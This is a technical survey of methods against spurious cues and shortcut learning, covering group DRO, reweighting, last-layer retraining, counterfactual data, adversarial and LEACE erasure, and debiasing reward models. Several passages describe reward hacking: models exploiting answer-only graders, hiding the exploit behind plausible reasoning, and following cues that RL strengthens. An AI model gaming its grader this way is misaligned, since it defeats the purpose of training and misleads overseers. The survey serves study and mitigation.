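# Stopping a model from using an unwanted cue, named in advance or found automatically

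## What an unwanted cue is and how much of it can be specified

An unwanted cue is a feature of a model's input that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the developers do not want the model to rely on. The textbook case is an image classifier that is meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds but learns to use the background, because most of the waterbirds in its training photographs have water behind them. It does well on similar photographs but badly on a duck in a field. Researchers have studied this problem under many names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching people's faces. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using these names mostly cite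 work from their own community.

Methods against unwanted cues fall into two families. One suppresses a cue that a person has already named. The other searches for the cue or trains against failures that nobody has identified. How much a developer can specify about the cue largely determines which family they can use.

### Cues, groups and conflict examples

A *cue* is any property of the input or its context that a model can use to produce its output, such as a background, a word, a formatting tag, or a remark by the user. Whether a cue is *unwanted* depends on what the developers want the model to do, and no statistic can settle that. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the birds as an example. Someone who wanted to sort them by habitat would want the model to use the background, and the shape of the bird would be the distraction. Even a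 cue that matches the answer in every training example can be unwanted.

Researchers usually measure the damage by *group*, the set of all examples that share one combination of answer and cue value. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the bird dataset with two answers and two backgrounds, which makes four groups. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. These photographs and those of landbirds on water are *conflict examples*, in which the unwanted cue and the correct answer disagree.

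Each example has a cue value a and an answer y, which together define its group g = (a, y). *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so on data with the same group proportions as the training set, a model could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only a little over one percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

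### What happens inside and around a language model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers that an experimenter can add to the activations or subtract from them.

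A direction in a model's activations can produce quite specific behaviour. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) studied cues such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. They took the difference in activations at one early layer between a model trained as an assistant and the raw model it came from, and added that direction to the raw model. The raw model then gave the suggested wrong answer on 87% of 120 test items, compared with 78% for the assistant. Adding a random direction did not raise the raw model's rate.

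Developers turn a raw model into an assistant in stages. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as dialogues for the model to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the final answer or a *reward model*, a separate network that has learned from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the cue's influence had grown in 12 of 13 tests.

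Many models write out a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that precedes the answer, but graders often ignore it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker of final answers gives the same score to a careful deduction and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. This allows *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits of a reward or measurement mechanism, which it places within the broader class of behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Using an unwanted cue can also be reward hacking, as when a model uses an answer leaked in the prompt and the grader checks only the answer.

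### A thousand questions with a guess attached

Suppose developers train a language model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Every prompt contains a user's guess at the answer. The guess is right in 950 cases and wrong in 50, and the grader checks only the letter the model chooses.

A model that copies the guess scores 95% overall and 0% on the 50 conflict examples. Suppose a model that ignores the guess and reads the question scores 80% on both. Ordinary training favors copying by 15 points, and would favor it even in a model that could do both. Reading fails on 190 of the 950 questions where the guess is right, and succeeds on 40 of the 50 where the guess is wrong. So when exactly one of the two is right, it is the guess in 190 cases and the reading in 40, and a model that relies on its own reading in those cases loses reward. Copying earns more reward whenever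 the guess is right more often than the model's reading, which here means more than 80% of the time.

Worst-group accuracy reverses the ranking, with the copier scoring 0%. But the conflict groups are small. Four possible answers and four possible guesses make 16 groups, and the 12 where the guess differs from the answer share 50 examples, about four each.

In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to rate the quality of photographs. They added a hint to each prompt, an unverified "preliminary rating" of either 4.50 or 1.50. For about 90% of the training images, the high number went with a good picture and the low number with a bad one. They then measured how closely the model's ranking of new images matched that of human judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The model scored 0.878 when the hints still pointed the right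 way and −0.011 when they were reversed. A control model, trained on the same images with the hints shuffled, scored between 0.81 and 0.82 in both conditions.

The untrained model in this experiment already followed the numerical hint, so reinforcement learning strengthened an existing tendency, while training with shuffled hints nearly removed it. The cue also did not need to mean anything. When prompts differed only in whether a neutral sentence appeared once or eight times, the trained model's score still fell from 0.891 to 0.594 when the cue was reversed.

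If the guess in the example were instead right in all 1,000 cases, copying would score 100%, reading would still score 80%, and there would be no conflict examples. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this a perfect spurious correlation. Worst-group accuracy would no longer help, because the groups on which the copier fails would be empty and the copier would be perfect on the rest. More data from the same source would only add more right guesses.

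### What the developer can supply

| What the developer has | In the example | Methods that start from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue labels on every training example | A record of the letter guessed in each of the 1,000 prompts | Reweighting the groups; erasing the cue from the activations |
| Cue labels on a small validation set | The same record for a few further prompts | Retraining the last layer on balanced data; inferring groups from the model's errors and using the labels to tune |
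| A way to insert or remove the cue | A script that adds, deletes or changes the guess | Consistency training |
| The ability to recognise the cue when shown it | A person who sees that part of the model responds to users' opinions and calls that irrelevant | Inspecting internal features; judging written reasoning or actions |
| None of these | Nobody has noticed that the prompts contain guesses | Searching errors, clusters and text patterns; latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations to provoke failures |

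Sagawa and colleagues assumed labels on every example, but Delzer and Bender object that annotation by hand is often infeasible. They also found that validation sets with very few minority examples make the choice of settings unreliable. In the worked example, a validation set of 100 prompts in the original proportions contains five conflict examples, so a single answer changes the measured accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

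Developers can sometimes choose a model without cue labels in the validation data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst answer class lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. This works only if the failures lower accuracy on some answer class. If right and wrong guesses are spread evenly over four letters, the copying model scores 95% on every letter and is selected. In an intermediate case, the developer knows the type of cue to expect but has not labelled any examples. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) uses such knowledge to alter the training images.

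A lower row in the table can be more useful than a higher one. When the guess is right in all 1,000 of 1,000 examples, full labels are useless because there are no wrong guesses to give more weight to. A script that changes the guess is very useful because it can make any number of conflict examples. It also makes it possible to isolate the cue's effect. Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions with and without a cue and counted how often a correct answer switched to the suggested wrong one. The rate ranged from 4% to 98% across the assistant models and four types of cue they tested.

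Consistency training builds on the same ability and teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing the cue as it would to the same prompt without it. The developer should be careful in defining what is unwanted, because cues are sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report that 239 of the 1,213 cues in their training data were right, and argue that a good remedy would let the model keep following those.

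A developer with none of these things has to find a substitute. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) lists some that researchers have tried, including the examples a model gets wrong and clusters in its internal representations. Each substitute relies on an assumption about how the cue differs from the real task, and formal proofs show that discovering the cue requires some assumption of this kind.

### Cues that nobody can separate and cues that nobody knows

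Samuel Marks, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), distinguishes two reasons developers may fail to remove a cue. They may never have thought of it, or they may know what it is but have no data that separates it from the task.

The second situation is the 1,000-out-of-1,000 case without the script. Marks's example is a model that might be giving either the answer it has worked out to be correct or the answer the human believes to be correct. The difference is easy to name, but the two kinds of model behave identically on every question where the human is right, and nobody can label the answer on questions where the human is wrong. Marks attributes most of interpretability's expected value to cases like this, and only about 35% to discovering problems nobody anticipated. In SHIFT, a method he developed with colleagues, a person picks out the internal features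 that belong to a known cue, and no labelled conflict examples are needed.

One critic doubted that the situation would come up much if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. That seems right for a cue like a user's guess, since a wrong guess takes seconds to write. It is less convincing when the people who would write the conflict examples share the mistake those examples are meant to expose. A method that searches for unknown cues adds little when the developer can already name the cue but lacks the data.

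### Why a reasoning strategy is harder to specify

A *reasoning strategy* is a recurring way of reaching an answer, such as deriving it, guessing and checking, or starting from a suggested answer and writing a justification for it. Developers may want to suppress a strategy, just as they may want to suppress reliance on a background. But a strategy is not a cue by the definition above, because it is something the model does and need not correspond to anything in the input.

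Some strategies are triggered by something in the prompt. If a model justifies answers suggested in the prompt, for example, deleting the suggestion will reveal this. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes loopholes in the prompt from those that arise only because a task has few possible answers, which have no trigger. A model that picks one of four options at random earns reward on about 250 of 1,000 questions, and the prompt contains no word that a developer could label or remove to prevent this.

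A strategy also spans many steps, any of which may look harmless alone. For example, trying a value and checking it is a valid way to solve some equations but not an adequate substitute for a proof. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the strategy either. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls reward hacking implicit when the chain of thought looks plausible but hides the exploit. Li and colleagues showed that a model's answers can come to depend little on its written reasoning. They replaced a model's reasoning about one photograph with its reasoning about another. Before reinforcement learning, this made the ratings much worse, from 0.601 to 0.053. In one of the trained models, they fell only from 0.931 to 0.920.

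Checking only final answers can miss a model's reliance on an unwanted cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run code, and attached a tag resembling a web-index reference to its factual questions. When the same tag was added to school mathematics problems, where searching is no use, the rate of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed, at 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it. A second language model then judged whether each call was necessary and triggered a penalty when it was not, which cut the search rate to 0.2%. This method did not require identifying the tag, but it did require a clear standard for what counts as an unnecessary step. Such a standard is easy to write for a web search on a sum, but much harder for a guess in the middle of a long derivation.

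## Reweighting the training data when the cue is labelled

A developer who knows the cue's value in every training example can make the rare conflict examples count for more.

### Making the groups

Besides the bird photographs, Sagawa and colleagues divided two other datasets into groups by answer and cue, and later papers adopted both as benchmarks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the answer is hair colour and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used negations, so the cue is a word such as "never" or "nobody" in the second sentence. With three answers and a cue that is either present or absent, MultiNLI has six groups. A short script can label the cue in MultiNLI,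 but a person has to look at the photographs to label it in CelebA.

In the 1,000-question example, a script can compare each guess with the answer key. The simplest grouping separates the 950 right guesses from the 50 wrong ones.

### Equal weights and subsampling

Suppose each conflict example counts 19 times, so that the 50 conflict examples weigh as much as the other 950. Copying the guess then scores 950 out of 1,900, or 50%, while reading the question still scores 80%. Reading the question scores higher than copying at any weight above 4.75.

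With a weight of 19, the guess is still useful. It is right half the time, while a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that is unsure after reading gains by following it. Balancing all 16 combinations of answer and guess removes this advantage. If the letters are evenly spread, each conflict example then gets a weight of 57, and copying the guess scores 25%, the same as chance.

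*Subsampling* reaches the same balance by discarding data. The developer keeps all 50 conflict examples, picks 50 of the rest at random, and trains on those 100 examples.

Neither method helps if the guess is right in all 1,000 questions, because there are then no conflict examples to weight or to keep.

### Training on the worst group

Equal weights do not guarantee equal performance, because some groups are harder than others. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) on group g for a model with parameters θ. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO looks for the parameters whose worst group does best:

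min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights summing to 1, and alternates between two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η sets the step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
2. Update the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, the sum of q_g·L_g.

In practice, it estimates the losses from small batches of examples. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, and η is 0.1. One update raises the second group's weight from 50% to about 54%. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would raise it to 86%. As the model improves on that group, the group's loss falls and its weight stops rising.

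If the loss in the worked example is the share of wrong answers, the copier's worst-group loss is 1 and the reader's is 0.2. The objective therefore favours reading, without anyone working out the number 19.

The adaptive weights mattered most on MultiNLI. Giving the groups equal weight produced 64.8% worst-group accuracy, slightly below the 66.4% of standard training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a small example in which no fixed weights produce the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

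Researchers now use group DRO on language models, though not always with groups defined by cues. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics problems by how often the model currently solved them. Weighting the hard groups more heavily raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by a relative average of 10.6%. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses data sources as the groups, and warns that adaptive weighting can take a lot of computation or be hard to fit into large training systems.

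Reweighting can fail in reinforcement learning if the model always follows the cue. In the method that Panaganti and colleagues built on, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces the ones that score above that question's average. If the model copies the wrong guess in every answer, they all score zero and none is above average, so the training signal is zero even with a weight of 19. The developer would have to apply the weights while the model still sometimes disagrees with the guess, or find a way to make it try other answers.

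### Why small groups are easily memorised

Group DRO alone did little to improve worst-group accuracy in some of the original experiments. With ordinary settings, the networks reached almost 100% training accuracy on every group, including the smallest. Every group's loss was then close to zero, so there was almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. On new CelebA photographs, standard training and group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

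The solution was stronger *regularisation*, which here means any restraint that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large parameters heavily or stopped training early. A restrained model has to make some training errors, and the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. On the birds, adding a heavy penalty to standard training made performance on the rare groups worse, and worst-group accuracy was only 21.3%. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%.

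Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the penalised bird model, the drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, gives small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for why large models do this. A model that relies on the cue must memorise only the conflict examples, while a model that ignores it must memorise every example it would otherwise get wrong. In the worked example, a copier has 50 answers to memorise and a reader has 200. A large enough model can reach perfect training accuracy either way, and training tends to find the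 solution that needs less memorising. Reweighting does not change these counts. Subsampling leaves 100 questions, of which the copier must still memorise 50 but the reader only 20.

Their experiments fit this account. On CelebA with reweighted groups, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for large ones. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The proof covers only a simple linear classifier, but a large language model could certainly memorise 50 answers. Developers often fine-tune for only a few passes over the data, which gives some of the protection of early stopping.

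### Retraining only the last layer

A method that needs less computation retrains only the network's last layer, which turns internal features into a choice of answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) called it Deep Feature Reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a classifier in the standard way, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. Only the held-out set needs group labels, and the retraining can take minutes on a single graphics processor.

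This works if the network has already learned the intended features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that by training a classifier on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test photographs, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. So a small balanced set can help even when the cue always predicts the label in the training data, where reweighting is useless.

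The intended feature was harder to recover when the cue was always right and much simpler than the task. In the hardest case, the cue was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the task was to tell a car from a truck. A letter in a prompt is likewise much simpler than an exam question, although a language model may have learned to answer such questions before it sees the guesses.

Other researchers had reported gains from retraining the last layer even on unbalanced data, which suggested that the retraining itself helped. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separately varied the balance of the original training set and the held-out set used for retraining. Retraining clearly beat standard training only when the held-out set was the better balanced of the two. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance, and the developer still needs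 conflict examples.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent from three papers. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the answer is whether a comment is toxic and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Paper and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues: standard training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 | – |
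| Equal group weights | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues: standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues: standard training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal group weights | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
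| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

These results are old, and the image and text classifiers are tiny by today's standards. The last four rows come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* by Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), who tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset. Standard training did far better in their experiments than in earlier work. On the birds, group DRO beat it by 1.6 points, compared with 27.7 in the original paper. Some of the early gains may reflect poorly tuned baselines, though all the methods used group labels in the validation data to choose their settings.

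Group DRO still had the highest average over the four datasets, at 80.5%, against 78.8% for subsampling and 78.4% for equal weights. But without MultiNLI, subsampling would come first. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass over its data, compared with 39 for group DRO, so it is a sensible method to try first.

### Creating the missing conflict examples

*Counterfactual data augmentation* creates conflict examples by editing existing ones. For example, if the guess is right in all 1,000 questions, a script can replace 750 of the guesses with wrong letters. Copying the guess then scores 25%, while reading still scores 80%.

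That edit changes the cue and keeps the answer, but the reverse may be easier when the cue is part of the text's meaning. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to do this for film reviews and for pairs of sentences like those in MultiNLI. For example, an editor might rewrite the first sentence of a pair so that the second, left unchanged, no longer contradicted it. A revised sentence took about four minutes and cost $0.65, plus $0.15 for each check by another worker. The whole study cost $10,778.

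To measure the effect on the cue, Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence, which should not be enough to judge how the two sentences are related. It scored 60.2% after training on original pairs and 44.0% after training on the same number of original and revised pairs combined. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34.7%.

Language models can now do the editing, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025), which used SNLI, a dataset with the same task as MultiNLI. A word-count statistic first picked out word pairs that predicted an answer, without anyone having to list the cues by hand. One pair, "nobody is", appeared 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. A language model then made small changes to the first sentence of selected examples to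 change the correct answer, leaving the second sentence as it was. Two other model calls checked each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only the edits that passed both checks. In the resulting test pairs, "nobody is" went with a contradiction exactly half the time.

Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small classifier on 14,631 original examples containing these word pairs, their 14,631 edited versions, and 29,262 random examples from the ordinary training data. The random examples changed on every pass. The main measure was consistency, the share of test pairs in which the classifier got both the original and the edited version right.

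| Training | Consistency | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.5% | 89.4% |
| Only the originals and their edits | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| The same, mixed with changing ordinary examples | 81.0% | 88.4% |

The edited examples accounted for the gain in consistency, and the ordinary examples prevented most of the loss in accuracy. But the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training edits and contain the same kinds of word pairs, so the result does not show that the classifier would resist other cues or edits written by people.

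*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested classifiers on human-written edits. Training on edits generated by language models made the classifiers more robust on a topic-classification dataset, but less robust on English examples of the sentence-pair task. Delzer and Bender found more consistent benefits for images. When they compared methods on scarce data with very strong cues, adding counterfactual images to the training set was the most reliable method and did better than group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting.

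### When there is more than one cue

Each new cue multiplies the number of groups. The worked example has 16 groups, and five more yes-or-no cues would make 512, with an average of about two questions per group. Many groups would be empty, and a model could memorise the questions in the rest. Researchers sometimes merge cues to avoid this. For CivilComments, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained group DRO with a single label for whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities. A merged label can hide a failure that affects only one identity.

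Balancing the training data for one cue can make a model rely more on another cue that was left out of the groups. *ExMap* (2024) reports tests on photographs of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the answer. Retraining the last layer on data balanced for one of these cues made the classifier rely more on the other. Counterfactual edits have the same weakness because any collection of edits covers only some of the cues in real data, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out.

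## Erasing a labelled cue from the model's representations

Balancing the training data makes a cue less useful to the model but leaves it in the model's activations. *Erasure* changes the activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a named property in them. If no trace of a user's guess reaches the later layers, those layers cannot copy it. Like reweighting, erasure needs examples with the cue labelled.

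### Training against an adversary

One way to erase a cue is to train a second network to predict it, while training the main network to make that prediction fail. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed this method for a different purpose. They wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, to work on another kind, such as book reviews, so the property they removed was the source of each example. The same design works for any labelled cue and has three parts:

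1. An *encoder* h turns the input x into a list of numbers, h(x).
2. A *task head* c predicts the answer y from h(x).
3. An *adversary* adv predicts the cue z from h(x).

In the 1,000-question example, y is the correct letter and z is the letter the user guessed. Training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss, L(adv(h(x)), z). It adjusts the encoder and the task head to lower

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ·L(adv(h(x)), z)

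Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the adversary's predictions get worse. The constant λ sets how much this counts relative to performance on the task.

Both adjustments can happen in one training pass. Neural networks learn from *gradients*, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The gradient of the adversary's loss passes back through the adversary into the encoder, where it would normally make the cue easier to predict. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes h(x) forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so the encoder learns to make the cue harder to predict.

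### Why a new classifier can still find the cue

When the adversary does no better than chance, the cue appears to be gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether it really was. In one experiment, the model judged whether a tweet's sentiment was positive or negative, and the cue was the writer's race, which an earlier project had estimated from location and wording. They balanced the data so that race did not help predict sentiment and chance accuracy was 50% for both.

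Without an adversary, a classifier trained on the encoder's output predicted race correctly 64.5% of the time. When the encoder was trained against an adversary, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

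This is probably because the training objective only requires the current adversary to fail. The encoder and the adversary are trained together, so the encoder can keep changing the cue into a form the adversary has not yet learned to detect. A new classifier is trained on a fixed encoder, so the form of the cue stays the same while the classifier learns.

Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers could recover the cues even from the tweets used to train the encoder, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3% across four combinations of task and cue. This ruled out the explanation that the encoder had merely overfitted, removing the cue only from its training tweets. Rare words seem to be part of the cause. Tweets for which the new classifiers consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words, which may have received too few updates during training to lose their association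 with one group.

Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Developers using this method should therefore ignore the adversary's score and test the finished encoder with a classifier trained afterwards.

### Projecting the cue away

Linear erasure avoids this contest by working out which directions to remove from the activations of a finished model. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation x by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its output depends only on the part of x that lies along its weight vector w. Subtracting that part makes the classifier useless:

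x′ = x − w(w·x)/(w·w)

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) turned this into a procedure called *iterative null-space projection*. It trains a linear classifier to predict the cue, removes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains until no new linear classifier beats chance. They tested it on word vectors, where the cue was whether a word leaned male or female. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still recover the cue 85.0% of the time.

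The procedure needs many rounds because the weights of a trained classifier usually do not point exactly along the difference between the groups, so each projection leaves some of that difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) computed the average vector of each group and removed the direction between the two averages. This single projection hid the cue about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier procedure and changed the rest of the representation space less.

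### The condition that LEACE enforces

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are the right thing to look at. Let X be the activation and Z the cue, written as one 0-or-1 variable for each value it can take. The following statements are equivalent:

- Every number in X has zero covariance with every variable in Z, or Cov(X, Z) = 0.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the cue.
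- No linear predictor of the cue has a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss function (a broad class that includes the usual ones).

Many edits meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that meets it while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

E[X] is the average activation. W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the data so that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. P is the projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the cue. In order, the formula does the following:

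1. Subtract the average activation from x and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the part that lies in the cue's directions.
3. Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from x.

This erasure removes very little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one whitened direction for a cue with two values. For a guess at one of four letters, it removes at most three. When Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from a language model's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and still left some of the information.

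They also tested LEACE on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, with gender as the cue. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

That rise is compatible with the guarantee, which covers the averages for all men and all women but not, for example, the averages for male and female nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed this problem, and in some experiments trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. A developer can check for it by testing for the cue separately among the examples that share each correct answer, as well as over the whole dataset.

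### What erasure costs when the cue and the task overlap

Suppose the whitened activations have only two dimensions. The cue lies along (0.6, 0.8) and the task along (1, 0). Both vectors have length 1, and their overlap, the dot product, is 0.6. Erasing the cue removes that much of its direction from the task vector:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The remaining vector has length √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8. A linear classifier can now account for only 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the task signal, because the other 36% lay along the cue's direction.

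In general, an overlap of c leaves a length of √(1 − c²). In the 1,000-question example, the guess is right 95% of the time, so its correlation with the answer is about 0.93 if the letters and the errors are evenly spread. If the activations encode both linearly, erasing the guess leaves the answer with a length of only 0.36, or 13% of its variance.

If the guess is right in all 1,000 questions, grouping the examples by guess is the same as grouping them by answer, so making the averages equal across guesses also makes them equal across answers. Erasure therefore still needs conflict examples, where the guess and the answer differ.

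Inserting random guesses with a script solves much of this problem, because the developer can then fit the eraser on prompts where the guess and the answer are unrelated. The developer can then apply it to any prompt. The representations of the guess and the answer may still overlap if the model uses the same directions for both. SPLINCE, a variant that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* examines, also removes the activations' covariance with the cue but preserves their covariance with the correct answer. It cannot do both when the cue and the answer always match.

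### What nonlinear layers can recover

A nonlinear classifier can still detect a cue that has zero covariance with the activations. Suppose the activations for one value of a cue are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for the other are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, which identifies the cue. The next layer of a neural network can learn to do something similar.

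Erasing a cue at one layer does not keep it out of later layers. Belrose and colleagues proposed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. The developer fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited activations to the second, fits another eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the activations that reach later layers.

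Belrose and colleagues used this procedure to test how much language models depend on parts of speech. Erasing part-of-speech information from a 7-billion-parameter model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. So the procedure can remove information that a model uses. But parts of speech are an extremely broad property, and they say that tests on much narrower properties are still needed.

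Even concept scrubbing doesn't guarantee that the nonlinear computation inside each layer can't use the cue. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a cue from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. They also say that a model trained with erasers in place might learn to encode the cue nonlinearly. Some methods instead block the weight updates that would teach the model to use the cue.

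### Removing biases from reward models

The linear guarantee is most useful just before a final linear layer, because no nonlinear step follows. Many reward models have such a layer and score a response as w·h + b, where h is the last activation, w is the weight vector of the *reward head* and b is a constant. A cue that raises this score is especially harmful, because reinforcement learning will teach the language model to produce that cue more often.

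Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured such biases in five reward models: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small text model. For each bias, they built pairs of responses that differed in the unwanted property, such as a long and a short version of the same correct answer. They took the difference between the two sets' average activations and projected that direction out, without the whitening used in LEACE.

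To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems with correct answers (about 171 words), longer versions of the same answers (about 477 words), and wrong answers (about 184 words). They counted how often the reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one. To test for overconfidence, they began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and measured how much this lowered accuracy on four sets of questions. The table shows the results before and after projection.

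| Reward model | Accuracy with short correct answers (%) | Accuracy with long correct answers (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
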